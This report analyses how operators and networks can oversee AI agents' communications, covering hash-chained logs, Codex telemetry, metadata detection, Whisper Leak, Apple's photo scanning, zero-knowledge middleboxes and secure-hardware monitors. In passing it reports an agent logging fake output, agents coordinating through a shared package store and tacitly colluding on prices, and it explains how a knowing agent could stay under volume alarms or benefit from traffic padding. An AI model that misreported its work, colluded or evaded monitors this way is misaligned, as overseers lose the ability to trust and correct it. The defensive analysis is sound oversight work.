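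The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. At one entry per connection, the previous section's fleet of 10,000 agents, with 5 million connections a day, would produce an average of 58 entries a second. Speed is therefore not a good reason to leave out this protection.

### False and missing entries

A hash chain can show that an entry has changed since an auditor saved the hash, but it can't show that the entry was true when the log received it, or reveal a message that nobody logged. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious machine "could insert garbage". If an agent records SPOOFTEST in place of a command's real output, as METR found in OpenAI's transcripts, the chain will preserve the false entry.

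The operator can reduce this problem by having the harness log an exact copy of each message it sends. This avoids the weakness of the readable copy proposed for Codex, which depended on the model's description of the message. The harness should run under a separate account that the agent can't use, and its password for the archive should let it add entries but not read or delete them.

An investigator can also compare the sender's record with the recipient's. When one American broker writes to another, the first must keep a copy and the second must keep the original. If the manufacturer and the pump supplier both kept logs, the manufacturer's agent could not hide a leaked customer list by falsifying only its own log. The two agents could still hide the leak if they cooperated and each could falsify its own log.

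### Redaction and deletion

The log is less dangerous if it never contains the most sensitive information. OpenClaw now uses references in place of passwords and other secrets, which keeps the secrets out of prompts, logs and transcripts. The agent in the pump example could write "supplier password", and the harness could substitute the real one after logging the message. Customers' names are harder to remove because an investigator may need them to recognise a leak. The harness could replace each name with a code and keep the list matching codes to names in a separate, better-protected file.

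The harness should make these changes before it calculates the hash, since later edits would look like tampering. Deleting old entries can look like tampering too. In the toy log, the operator could delete LOGIN and SEND but keep the hash 13, which is enough to check QUIT. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an operator delete selected entries and still prove that it kept everything it should have. If the deleted text was predictable, such as a customer's name, the remaining hash can be a small risk because someone could hash every likely name and look for a match. The harness should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it and delete that number along with the entry.

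The operator should set a deletion date for each kind of entry and check that deletion works. One Telegram message in a snapshot of TeleMessage's server was about three days old, and Lee couldn't explain why it was still in memory. The three-year retention period for brokers may be far too long for an agent's web requests but too short for a contract it negotiated. If a law sets a minimum period for AI logs, the operator can't delete them sooner.

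### OpenAI's logs of Codex

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how it records its own employees' use of Codex in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Codex can export several kinds of event:

- the user's prompts
- decisions to approve or refuse a tool call
- the results of tool calls
- the use of MCP servers
- connections that the network proxy allowed or blocked

Codex exports these events in OpenTelemetry, an open format for such records, so a company can collect them with its other security logs. Business and education customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's compliance service. In the pump example, the log could show the employee's request, any approval the agent needed, and the connection to the supplier. If a script ran behind the proxy, the log could also show where it connected, but not what each request contained.

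OpenAI argues that ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not why. When a security tool on an employee's computer flags something unusual, an AI agent reads the Codex logs to find the original request and what followed. It judges whether the event was expected, an honest mistake or a possible threat, and sends its analysis to the security team. This should work well for faults, but it is less reliable when the agent being logged wants to mislead the reader, because some of the log's text comes from that agent or from web pages it has read.

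OpenAI's example sends the events to a collecting program on the same computer, so the record is safe from the agent only once that program has forwarded it. The example also puts the logging settings in Codex's ordinary configuration file, rather than in the separate file OpenAI uses for requirements that users cannot override, such as sandbox and network rules. An operator that copies the example should make sure neither the employee nor the agent can turn logging off. OpenAI does not describe hash chains or an offline key, so an operator would have to add them in the system that receives the logs.

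Since June, the logs have also had a gap where OpenAI encrypts the instructions that Codex agents send to each other.

The security team's AI agent reads the logs only after another tool has raised an alarm, and no alarm revealed the Hugging Face attack until it was over. An operator could reduce the risk of missing an attack by having a monitor read a random sample of the logs every day, whether or not there has been an alarm.

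## Watching metadata instead of content

An operator can log its own agents' messages, but a network owner usually cannot log the messages of other people's agents on its network, and neither has time to read everything. Both can watch metadata instead. Encryption leaves much of it exposed, and a connection record takes up far less space than the content.

Suppose the manufacturer's network keeps a month of these records. The sites the laptop contacted would show who the suppliers are. The times would distinguish nightly price checks from those an employee starts by hand. If the sub-agent normally sends a supplier 40 kilobytes and one night sends 30 megabytes, someone should find out why. The manufacturer, or anyone else able to watch the connections, could learn all this without decrypting anything.

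### Telephone records and terrorism

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. Each record contained the two numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not what was said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains how analysts searched the records. They started from a "seed", a number that one of 22 officials had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. They could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If each telephone had called 100 new numbers, the three steps would have reached 100, then 10,000, then a million.

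The board, an independent federal agency, had access to classified files and examined the 12 cases that the intelligence agencies listed as successes. It sorted them by what the records had contributed, counting some cases more than once. In seven cases, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, nearly always details that the FBI had also obtained by other means. In five, they helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. In four, they gave investigators quick leads in an urgent inquiry, though none helped to stop an attack. In one, they arguably identified a previously unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack. The board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot.

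The investigation of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, shows why the records added so little. The NSA found Zazi by reading emails he sent to an Al Qaeda courier it was already monitoring. The telephone records later provided a number for one of his associates, whom the FBI already knew about.

The board concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value" and lacked an adequate legal basis. Two of its five members disagreed with the report's conclusions, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Defenders of the programme can also argue that, because intelligence work is cumulative, a tool may be useful without ever supplying the decisive clue. The board accepted this, but found little sign that the programme had achieved more than ordinary requests for particular suspects' records would have.

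Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Telephone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those within two steps of an approved number. It still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to a 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million telephone numbers, although the court orders behind them named only 11 targets. The companies had also sent some records that the NSA had no authority to receive. The agency could not separate these from the rest, so in 2018 it began deleting everything it had collected under the new law. It shut the system down in early 2019.

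The successor programme cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to a new investigation.

Terrorists are rare and some avoid telephones, so these results don't prove that metadata would be equally unhelpful with AI agents. But both programmes needed a seed, meaning a known starting point. Once an operator knows that one agent has misbehaved, connection records can quickly show which other agents it did and did not contact. Without a seed, finding the first bad agent requires a program that can recognise bad traffic by its pattern.

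### Recognising malware in encrypted traffic

Security companies have tried using metadata to detect malware. In *Deciphering Malware's use of TLS (without Decryption)*, Anderson, Paul and McGrew (2016), who worked at the network equipment maker Cisco, compared 225,740 encrypted connections made by malicious programs with 225,000 from a company network. Each malicious program ran for five minutes on a sealed-off computer. Their classifier used the sizes and timing of the packets (the small pieces in which a network carries data), the frequency of each byte value, and the unencrypted messages that open a TLS connection. Malware tended to offer older, weaker ciphers in those messages than the company's computers did.

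| What the classifier could use | Accuracy | Malware caught at a strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, timing and byte frequencies | 98.9% | 1.3% |
| Opening messages only | 98.2% | 63.8% |
| Both | 99.6% | 92.8% |

The accuracy figures are nearly the same in all three rows, but a classifier without the opening messages was almost useless at the strict setting, which allowed one false alarm for every 10,000 correct detections. A buyer who compared these products by accuracy alone would not notice the difference.

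The malware ran on Windows XP, an old operating system that the company hardly used, so the classifier might only have learned to recognise Windows XP. When Anderson and colleagues removed the connections that matched Windows XP's standard list of ciphers, accuracy stayed at 99.6% but the strict result fell to 87.2%. The classifier had therefore learned something about malware as well. It caught 78.5% of connections from Dridex, a type of malware that was harder to detect because it was missing from the training data and varied its opening messages. This rose to 97.9% when the researchers also told the classifier whether the server had signed its own certificate.

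An observer on the network can no longer count on that clue. According to *ProtoTab* (2026), TLS 1.3 encrypts the opening exchange after the server's first reply, including the certificate. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, also hides the name of the website. These changes are removing the information that made the 2016 classifier reliable and leaving the sizes and timing that caught 1.3%.

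### Why published accuracy was too high

Later researchers trained large neural networks on the raw bytes of encrypted traffic and reported that the networks could identify the website or application behind it with up to 98% accuracy. Two groups re-examined this work in 2025, and both found that the networks had mostly learned shortcuts.

One problem was that many "encrypted traffic" classifiers had been trained mainly on unencrypted traffic. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, checked the datasets that most of these studies relied on. In a popular dataset for studying virtual private networks, they could identify no encryption in 98.9% of the sessions. In a dataset of malware traffic, the figure was 94.7%.

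The researchers then retrained two leading models, ET-BERT and YaTC, 348 times on properly encrypted traffic from ten websites, hiding different information each time. With nothing hidden, the models averaged 96% and 90%. When the researchers replaced the device addresses, network addresses and port numbers with random values, the averages fell to 51% and 62%. A network owner can normally see the addresses, so it is reasonable for a model to use them. But a simple list can also match an address to a website, and a model that has memorised addresses will fail when they change.

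Some earlier researchers had also claimed that the models could find patterns in the encrypted bytes. Given only those bytes, ET-BERT scored between 9% and 14%, about as well as guessing among ten websites. YaTC scored 22% to 38%, but rose to 33% to 50% when Wickramasinghe and colleagues overwrote the encrypted bytes with identical filler, which left only their length. So the encryption was sound, and the useful information was how much data each packet carried.

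The other group, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), found a flaw in how researchers had tested the models. Packets from one connection share numbers that identify that connection. Most earlier studies had put some packets from a connection in the training data and others in the test data, so a model could recognise the connection without learning anything about the website. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, the group kept all the packets from a connection in either the training data or the test data. The earlier models then barely reached 40% accuracy on a task with 120 websites. Guessing would score under 1%, so the packets did contain information about the website, but a much simpler method did at least as well as any of the neural networks.

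Labels can be wrong too. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, audited 13 public collections and found that some gave every connection in a recording the same label, so that background traffic from Windows counted as Skype. Others kept only the connections that were easy to label. The researchers also recorded website visits themselves, so that they could trace each connection to the visit that caused it. A common labelling rule would have kept only 13.6% of those connections. Three classifiers trained on that easily labelled portion scored 13 to 43 percentage points lower when tested on all the connections.

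The 2016 malware results came from a different kind of classifier, so none of this directly refutes them. But Anderson and colleagues also split their main data at random, so connections from the same malicious program could appear in both the training and test sets. Their test on malware from later months is better evidence, though it could not measure false alarms because it included no ordinary traffic.

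Anyone who offers to detect harmful agents from encrypted traffic should have to pass a test on agents, networks and dates that were not in the detector's training data. Operators are well placed to supply that test because the harness can record which agent opened each connection and what that agent was doing.

### Whisper Leak

Sizes and timing can reveal a great deal when the observer knows exactly what to look for. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed this for encrypted conversations with chatbots. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, exploited the way a chatbot displays its answer a few letters at a time. The provider often sends each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the letters but adds only a constant number of bytes:

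encrypted size = original size + constant

An observer who subtracts the constant learns each token's length and arrival time, but not the token itself. The sequence of lengths and delays differs between an answer about the law and one about rainbows.

The researchers chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They put each version to each of 28 models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to pick out the replies about money laundering and tested them on new versions of the question. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98%, where 100% means that it ranks every conversation about money laundering above all the others.

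They also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of those conversations for 17 models without any false alarms. That would be enough for a government looking for people to question, since it would not need to find everyone.

This second result is less certain than it looks. No model's test could have included more than 11,716 ordinary conversations. Even with no false alarms among that many, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, among 100,000 ordinary conversations and 10 about money laundering, the classifier might find 2 of the 10 and raise 26 false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about the projection. But they also found that more training data improved the attack, and combining several conversations by the same person, which they did not try, should improve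 it further.

They tested three countermeasures:

- Random padding adds a piece of text of random length to each token, so that the size of a packet no longer gives the length of the token.
- Batching sends several tokens together, which leaves the observer with fewer and vaguer measurements.
- Packet injection mixes in fake packets at random moments. It doubles or triples the traffic but doesn't delay the answer.

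Each defense lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Sending tokens in batches of five worked much better on most of the other models in that test. The researchers thought padding probably reduced the danger below a practical level for the time being.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced defences by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined or never replied. The published scores all predate these defences.

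The attack works on agents as well as chatbots. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, another 2025 study, found that the rhythm of an agent's work and tool calls could reveal which agent a person was using and something about that person. A rival on the manufacturer's network might learn this way that the manufacturer was preparing a bid or consulting a legal agent.

Padding also protects a harmful agent from a network owner trying to detect it, since the network owner relies on the same sizes and delays as an eavesdropper. It doesn't affect the provider's monitoring, because the provider has the plaintext. A rule that relied on network owners to detect harmful agents would therefore give governments a reason to discourage padding, which would reduce everyone's privacy.

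### Ten harmful sessions in a million

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it will flag 9.9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

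In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Raising *d* from 99% to 100% would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be real, the provider would have to cut *f* to about one in 100,000.

The malware classifier gives an idea of how hard that is. At its strict setting, it wrongly flagged about one harmless connection in 11,000. If it did as well on the million sessions as it did in the laboratory, it would catch 9 of the 10 harmful ones and raise about 93 false alarms, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

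The usual solution is to run a second, more expensive check only on the sessions the first one flags. Suppose an AI reviewer reads the full log of each flagged session, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful sessions left | Harmless sessions left | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the metadata detector | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
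| Flagged again by the AI reviewer | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |

At 10 cents a log, the second check costs about $1,000 a day, compared with $100,000 for reading every log. If a person then needs 15 minutes for each of the remaining 109 sessions, the work takes about 27 hours, which four people could do in a day. However, the reviewer misses another harmful session each day.

The table assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. This may be too optimistic, because a session that looks odd from its traffic may also look odd in the log. For example, a security test that the operator has authorised would resemble an attack in both. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless sessions it received, about 2,000 would remain, and reading them would take 500 hours a day. The reviewer also needs the log, so a network owner who has only metadata can't run this second check without asking the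 operator.

Harmful agents that work together are much easier to find. Suppose the provider sorts its million sessions into 100,000 groups of ten that share a file store, and raises an alarm only when the detector flags at least five sessions in one group. If false alarms are independent, the chance of five or more in a harmless group is about 252 × 0.01⁵, or one in 40 million, so a harmless group would trigger the alarm about once a year. If the ten harmful sessions were all in one group, the provider would almost certainly catch them. Real groups would produce more false alarms, because agents in a group often do the same unusual but legitimate job. Even so, counting flagged sessions by group makes much better use of the same detector, though it doesn't help find a harmful agent working alone.

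### Abuse that platforms find without reading messages

Online platforms have extensive experience looking for rare harms among billions of messages. In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022), Riana Pfefferkorn, then at Stanford University, surveyed online services that together had billions of users. She distinguished methods that require the service to have access to any message at will, such as automatic scanning, from those that do not. The second group includes metadata analysis. It also includes user reports, because a person who reports a message gives the service a copy of it.

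The services rated user reports as the most useful way to find most kinds of abuse. Child sexual abuse imagery was the main exception. For that, they preferred automatic scanning, which can compare a picture with a list of known illegal ones. This makes sense, since people who exchange such pictures willingly have no reason to report each other. The survey recorded the services' own opinions, so it doesn't show how much abuse each method found or missed.

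The survey, often cited as evidence that platforms can police encrypted services, supports that claim for harassment or fraud, where the victim can see the message. It gives much less support to using metadata alone. For AI agents, the equivalent of a user report would come from an outsider who sees an agent's messages. A supplier might complain about an agent's strange questions, and a moderator did notice the agents' posts on the German wiki. Two cooperating agents are more like people who exchange illegal pictures, since neither has an obvious reason to report the other. The agents on OpenAI's message board did not report one another, so an overseer can't rely on reports to find such coordination.

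### Signals that suit agents

When an agent carries no identifier, its traffic can be hard to recognise and attribute. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which relays a large share of the world's web traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising automated visits as an ordinary Chrome browser to read websites that had refused its crawlers. Cloudflare said it could still recognise the traffic from network signals, and counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's automated browsers for Perplexity's.

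An operator doesn't have this problem with its own agents, and it knows what they are supposed to do. The clearest signal is contact between agents that should be isolated, because they normally have none. Ordinary network records may not show this contact. OpenAI's test agents communicated through a package store they had permission to use, so they never needed to connect to one another. The contact would have appeared in the store's own records, as a file that one agent uploaded and fifty others downloaded. To use this signal, an operator has to give each agent a separate login. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one, which would have made it hard to tell from the login who was writing to whom. The operator should also ignore files that the store itself fetched from outside, since many agents will download a popular package without communicating.

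Traffic volume is easier to measure. An overloaded server first led OpenAI's responders to the compromised package store, though they were not looking for messages. A simple counter would also have caught the sudden rush of edits by agents on the German wiki. The operator can set a low limit for an agent with a narrow job. For example, a sub-agent that checks prices should send far less data than it receives.

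But an agent that knows the limit can stay below it. If the alarm goes off when daily traffic is one megabyte above normal, the agent can leak just under a megabyte a day. That is enough for about 40,000 customer names at about 25 bytes each, which is more than a small manufacturer is likely to have. Volume limits are therefore better at stopping the theft of large archives than of short secrets.

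Synchronised behaviour is a third possible signal. If forty agents with different tasks all contact the same obscure website within ten minutes, one of them may have told the others about it, or they may have had the same idea independently, because copies of one model tend to solve similar problems in similar ways. The order of events can help distinguish these explanations. If each agent visited the website only after downloading the same file from the store, the file probably contained the address. If they visited it without reading anything in common, they probably did not coordinate. An investigator can check this from the store's and the network's records without opening any messages.

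### Harms that leave no pattern

Some harmful messages have the same metadata as harmless ones. A coding agent that plants a security hole uploads a file of about the same size, to the same place and at the same time of day, as one that does its job properly. An agent that gives customers false information sends replies with ordinary metadata. A payment to a fraudster can look like a payment to a supplier if the network owner sees only an encrypted connection to the bank.

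An operator can see who sent each encrypted instruction in Codex, who received it and when, but cannot read it. An order to delete a file and a warning to leave it alone could have the same sender, recipient, time and length.

Agents can also cause harm together without exchanging any messages. Two sellers' pricing agents might each learn that the other matches every price cut, and both stop cutting prices. Each only has to read the other's public price list, as an honest competitor would. The evidence would be in the prices and in each agent's reasons for setting them, which connection records do not contain.

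## Checking messages without revealing them

When metadata can't reveal a harm, something has to examine the content, but the overseer doesn't have to read it. The sender's device could compare the message with a list of forbidden material, or the sender could supply a mathematical proof that the message obeys a rule. A sealed computer could also run a monitoring program on the message and report only the result.

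### Apple's plan to check photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. This is client-side scanning, in which the user's device (the client) examines the plaintext, so it works even if the device later encrypts the material.

The check relied on a perceptual hash. With an ordinary hash such as SHA-256, the smallest edit to a file produces a completely different number. A perceptual hash is designed to stay the same when someone resizes or crops a picture. Apple called its version NeuralHash. Apple (2021) could not legally hold the illegal images, so child-safety organisations would supply their hashes. A hash would go on the list only if organisations in at least two countries had submitted it. The check had four steps:

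1. The phone calculates the hash of each photo it is about to upload and compares it with an encrypted copy of the list. The encryption hides the result from the phone's owner.
2. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted result and a version of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy.
3. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account reaches a threshold, initially 30 matches.
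4. Human reviewers look at the copies. If they confirm abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation.

Apple's design enforced the threshold with secret sharing. Suppose the threshold is two and the key that opens the vouchers is 7. The phone uses 7 as the starting height of a straight line that rises by 3 at each step, and puts one point from the line in each matching voucher. The first point has a height of 10 at step one, and the second has a height of 13 at step two. Anyone with both points can trace the line back to 7. A single point could lie on a line from any starting height, so it reveals nothing about the key. A threshold of 30 needs a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Phones would also send some vouchers filled with noise, so that Apple couldn't count the matches in an account below the threshold.

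### A one-in-a-trillion error rate

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the American list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million. Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is about 33 times the observed one. Apple said that with a threshold of 30 matches, the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion.

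If false matches are independent, the arithmetic easily supports this. A library of 5 million photos would have five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion. But people often take several photos of the same scene, and NeuralHash is meant to give similar pictures the same hash, so if one photo falsely matches, others like it may too. Somebody could also create false matches on purpose.

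Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash taken from Apple's software. Other researchers almost immediately produced a collision, meaning two different pictures with the same hash. One was a photo of a dog and the other looked like grey noise. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow then found two accidental collisions in ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.4 million pictures. They form about a trillion pairs, so accidental collisions were very rare, as Apple had said. The deliberate collisions were more worrying because anyone with the published code could make more.

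An attacker could use this to alter an illegal picture so that it no longer matches, or to make an innocent picture match and send it to someone else. Eric Rescorla, who edited the TLS 1.3 standard, wrote on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that neither attack was surprising. He was surprised only that a version of NeuralHash was already on Apple's devices.

Apple planned to run a second, independent hash on its servers before anyone reviewed the pictures. Educated Guesswork explains that this was meant to reject pictures altered to trick NeuralHash into a match. It should work if attackers can't test their pictures against the second hash. Neither the second hash nor the reviewers would catch an illegal picture altered to avoid a match, because the server would never open its voucher. The safeguards would therefore have protected innocent users much better than they caught careful offenders.

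Apple postponed the plan in September 2021. It abandoned the plan in December 2022 (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). In a 2023 letter, Apple said that scanning privately stored data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to wider surveillance.

### Who controls the list

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), largely the group that had opposed key escrow, made the second of these arguments in *Bugs in our Pockets* while the plan was still on hold. They argued that encrypting a message gives little protection if software has already searched it, and called client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". The software could also search photos and notes that the user never sent to anyone, which a wiretap can't do.

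Their main objection was that only policy decisions limited the search to images of abuse. A government could demand that Apple add other pictures to the list, and a software update could extend the search to text. Users couldn't tell what the hashes on their phones stood for. Apple had tried to address this by requiring organisations in two countries to agree on each hash, giving every user the same list, and letting outsiders audit how it made the list. These measures would have made it hard to target one person secretly, but they would not have prevented several governments from openly requiring a new category.

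Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the GCHQ officials who had proposed silently adding investigators to conversations, defended scanning in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, and wanted critics to assess particular designs against particular kinds of abuse. For instance, child-protection groups around the world could maintain the list so that no single government controlled it. This would be better than a list from one agency, but it relies on institutions to resist pressure for as long as the software is on people's phones, an assumption that Abelson and colleagues reject.

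Much of the dispute over client-side scanning disappears when a company scans messages from its own agents. Abelson and colleagues distinguish client-side scanning from antivirus software, which searches a device to protect its user. If a manufacturer checks its agent's outgoing files against its own customer list, the scanner is closer to antivirus software, because the manufacturer chooses the list and owns the laptop. If a regulator supplied a secret list instead, the manufacturer would be in the same position as Apple's users.

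### The EU negotiations in 2026

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse material, which opponents call "Chat Control", would have covered encrypted messages. According to Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*, governments in the Council of the EU dropped mandatory scanning from their position in November 2025 but kept voluntary scanning by companies.

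The temporary rules that allowed voluntary scanning expired on 3 April 2026 because the Council and the European Parliament had not agreed on an extension. In July, they adopted the *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which permits voluntary scanning again. The introduction to the regulation calls for companies to publish the number and rate of their false matches, which would be better evidence than a laboratory test like Apple's. According to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), the regulation lasts until April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal.

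The permanent law is still under negotiation. According to a German diplomatic cable from November, described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want companies to be able to look for new images and for adults grooming children, as well as known images. A hash list can't find new images or grooming, so companies would need AI classifiers. Apple's calculated error rate would be little help in estimating how many innocent people those classifiers would flag. Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and to specific users, with approval in advance.

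In late November, the negotiators provisionally excluded encrypted messages from voluntary scanning. A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council's negotiations, had proposed deleting the rules' explicit protection for these messages. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports the German Bar Association's warning that this could allow client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a campaigner, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the plans. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considers agreement by then far from certain.

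### Proving a statement without revealing the evidence

In client-side scanning, the overseer relies on the device to run the right software. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this reliance. It lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

The earlier example of key exchange can show how. Computer A had the secret number 6, and it sent the number 8, which is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. Suppose A now has to prove that it knows the secret behind the 8:

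1. A picks a random number, say 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
2. The checker tosses a coin and asks for either the random number or the random number plus the secret.
3. If the checker asks for the random number, A sends 3, and the checker confirms that 5³ leaves 10. If the checker asks for the sum, A sends 9. The checker confirms that 5⁹ leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8, which is 11.

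The checker can't work out the 6 from the 9 without knowing the 3, and A never answers both questions about the same random number. A real system also wraps large sums around so that their size reveals nothing. An impostor can prepare for either question but not both, so it fails half the time. Its chance of passing all 20 rounds is about one in a million.

Turning a whole calculation into equations makes it possible to prove much more complicated statements in a similar way, for example that an encrypted message obeys a network's rules.

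### Zero-knowledge middleboxes

A middlebox is a device on the path between two endpoints, such as the proxy in TLS interception. APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022), by one of the inventors, starts from a common problem. Before a computer visits a website, it asks a directory server for the site's address. Many schools and companies block harmful sites by reading these requests, but they can't do so when the requests are encrypted. A zero-knowledge middlebox could enforce the block without decrypting them:

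1. The network gives the laptop its list of blocked domains.
2. The laptop opens an ordinary TLS connection to the directory server, and the middlebox records the encrypted messages that set it up.
3. The laptop sends an encrypted request, with a proof that the request asks for a domain that is not on the list.
4. The middlebox checks the proof. If it is valid, the middlebox forwards the request without finding out which domain it names.

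The directory server needs no new software. The proof must also show that the laptop used the real key from that connection, a safeguard that Clipper's receiving chip lacked. Some TLS ciphers allow a sender to construct a message that decrypts to one text with one key and a different text with another. Without this safeguard, the laptop could use a false key to "prove" that a forbidden request was harmless.

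The laptop can use alphabetical order to prove that a domain isn't on a long list. Suppose "casino.example" and "spyware.example" are next to each other on the list. "pumps.example" falls between them, so it can't be on the list. The laptop proves that two such neighbours exist without revealing which they are. If the network stores the list in a hash tree like Crosby and Wallach's, finding an entry among 2 million takes only about 21 hashes.

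The inventors' 2022 prototype took several seconds to create each proof when the laptop kept its connection to the directory server open, and the middlebox took only 2 to 5 milliseconds to check it. Proofs for other rules took tens of seconds, and the laptop might have to store hundreds of megabytes of data to create them. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues (2022) called this too slow for interactive browsing but close enough to be worth improving.

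A later system called Zombie, by Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, does most of the calculation while the laptop is idle between requests. This reduced the delay for a directory request to less than 300 milliseconds. The laptop can also remove the delay by sending the request immediately and the proof later, but then the middlebox can only detect a violation, not prevent it. Zombie can also check text for patterns, such as the format of a credit card number.

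An agent can tolerate these delays better than a person waiting for a page. The script that checks five hundred product pages would need an extra 25 minutes if each proof took three seconds, or 2.5 minutes if each took 300 milliseconds. Such proofs could in principle replace the decryption in Codex's read-only mode. The agent's computer would prove that each request only fetches information, so the proxy would not need a substitute certificate or a copy of the plaintext.

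A manufacturer that owns the laptop has little reason to require these proofs, since it can log the requests much more easily. The method makes more sense when the network owner has no right to read the traffic, as in a data centre that hosts agents for competing companies. The owner would have to block all traffic without a valid proof, including any legitimate traffic for which nobody has yet developed a way to produce one.

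### Monitors in secure hardware

A rule about domains is fairly easy to turn into equations. An AI monitor that judges whether a message is dangerous is harder, because it may do billions of calculations for each word. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* took up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had run correctly on one input. Secure hardware can do a similar job much faster, but the overseer has to trust it.

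A suitable chip sets aside a protected area for a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. The chip also hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Before sending any data, a client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program outsiders have inspected. The client then encrypts the data so that only the protected program can decrypt it.

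Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software that runs on the service's servers and records it in a public log. An iPhone sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and to prevent its own staff from reading it. The service shows that a company can run large AI models this way for ordinary customers, although it doesn't monitor agents.

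OpenAI could use the same approach for the encrypted instructions in Codex. A monitor in secure hardware would decrypt each instruction, check it for dangerous requests and give the operator a signed result. The result would include a hash of the encrypted instruction so that nobody could attach the result to a different instruction. If OpenAI encrypts the instructions to prevent distillation, it could accept this kind of monitoring more easily than providing a readable copy.

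The operator might want to choose the monitor, since OpenAI's may not check for what worries the operator. But an operator that could run any program as a monitor could extract the text. One program could report whether the first letter comes before "n" in the alphabet, another could narrow it down further, and so on. Each yes-or-no result reveals at most one bit, and extracting a 200-character instruction, at 8 bits per character, would take up to 1,600 results. So OpenAI would have to limit how many monitors could examine each instruction.

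### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken these chips' protection. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted attestation keys from Intel's chips using software alone, and Intel had to release fixes. Two attacks published in October 2025 used electronics connected between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM needed about $50 of parts to get past the memory encryption of Intel and AMD servers. TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory. It recovered attestation keys, which an attacker could use to forge a statement that a protected program had run.

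Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attackers with this kind of physical access. An agent can't open a server and attach a device, so the 2025 attacks matter little if the overseer is worried only about the agent. But they matter a great deal if the operator uses attestation to check the provider's claims, because the provider or its hosting company has physical access to the machine. In the Codex example, OpenAI could in principle forge the result meant to reassure the operator.

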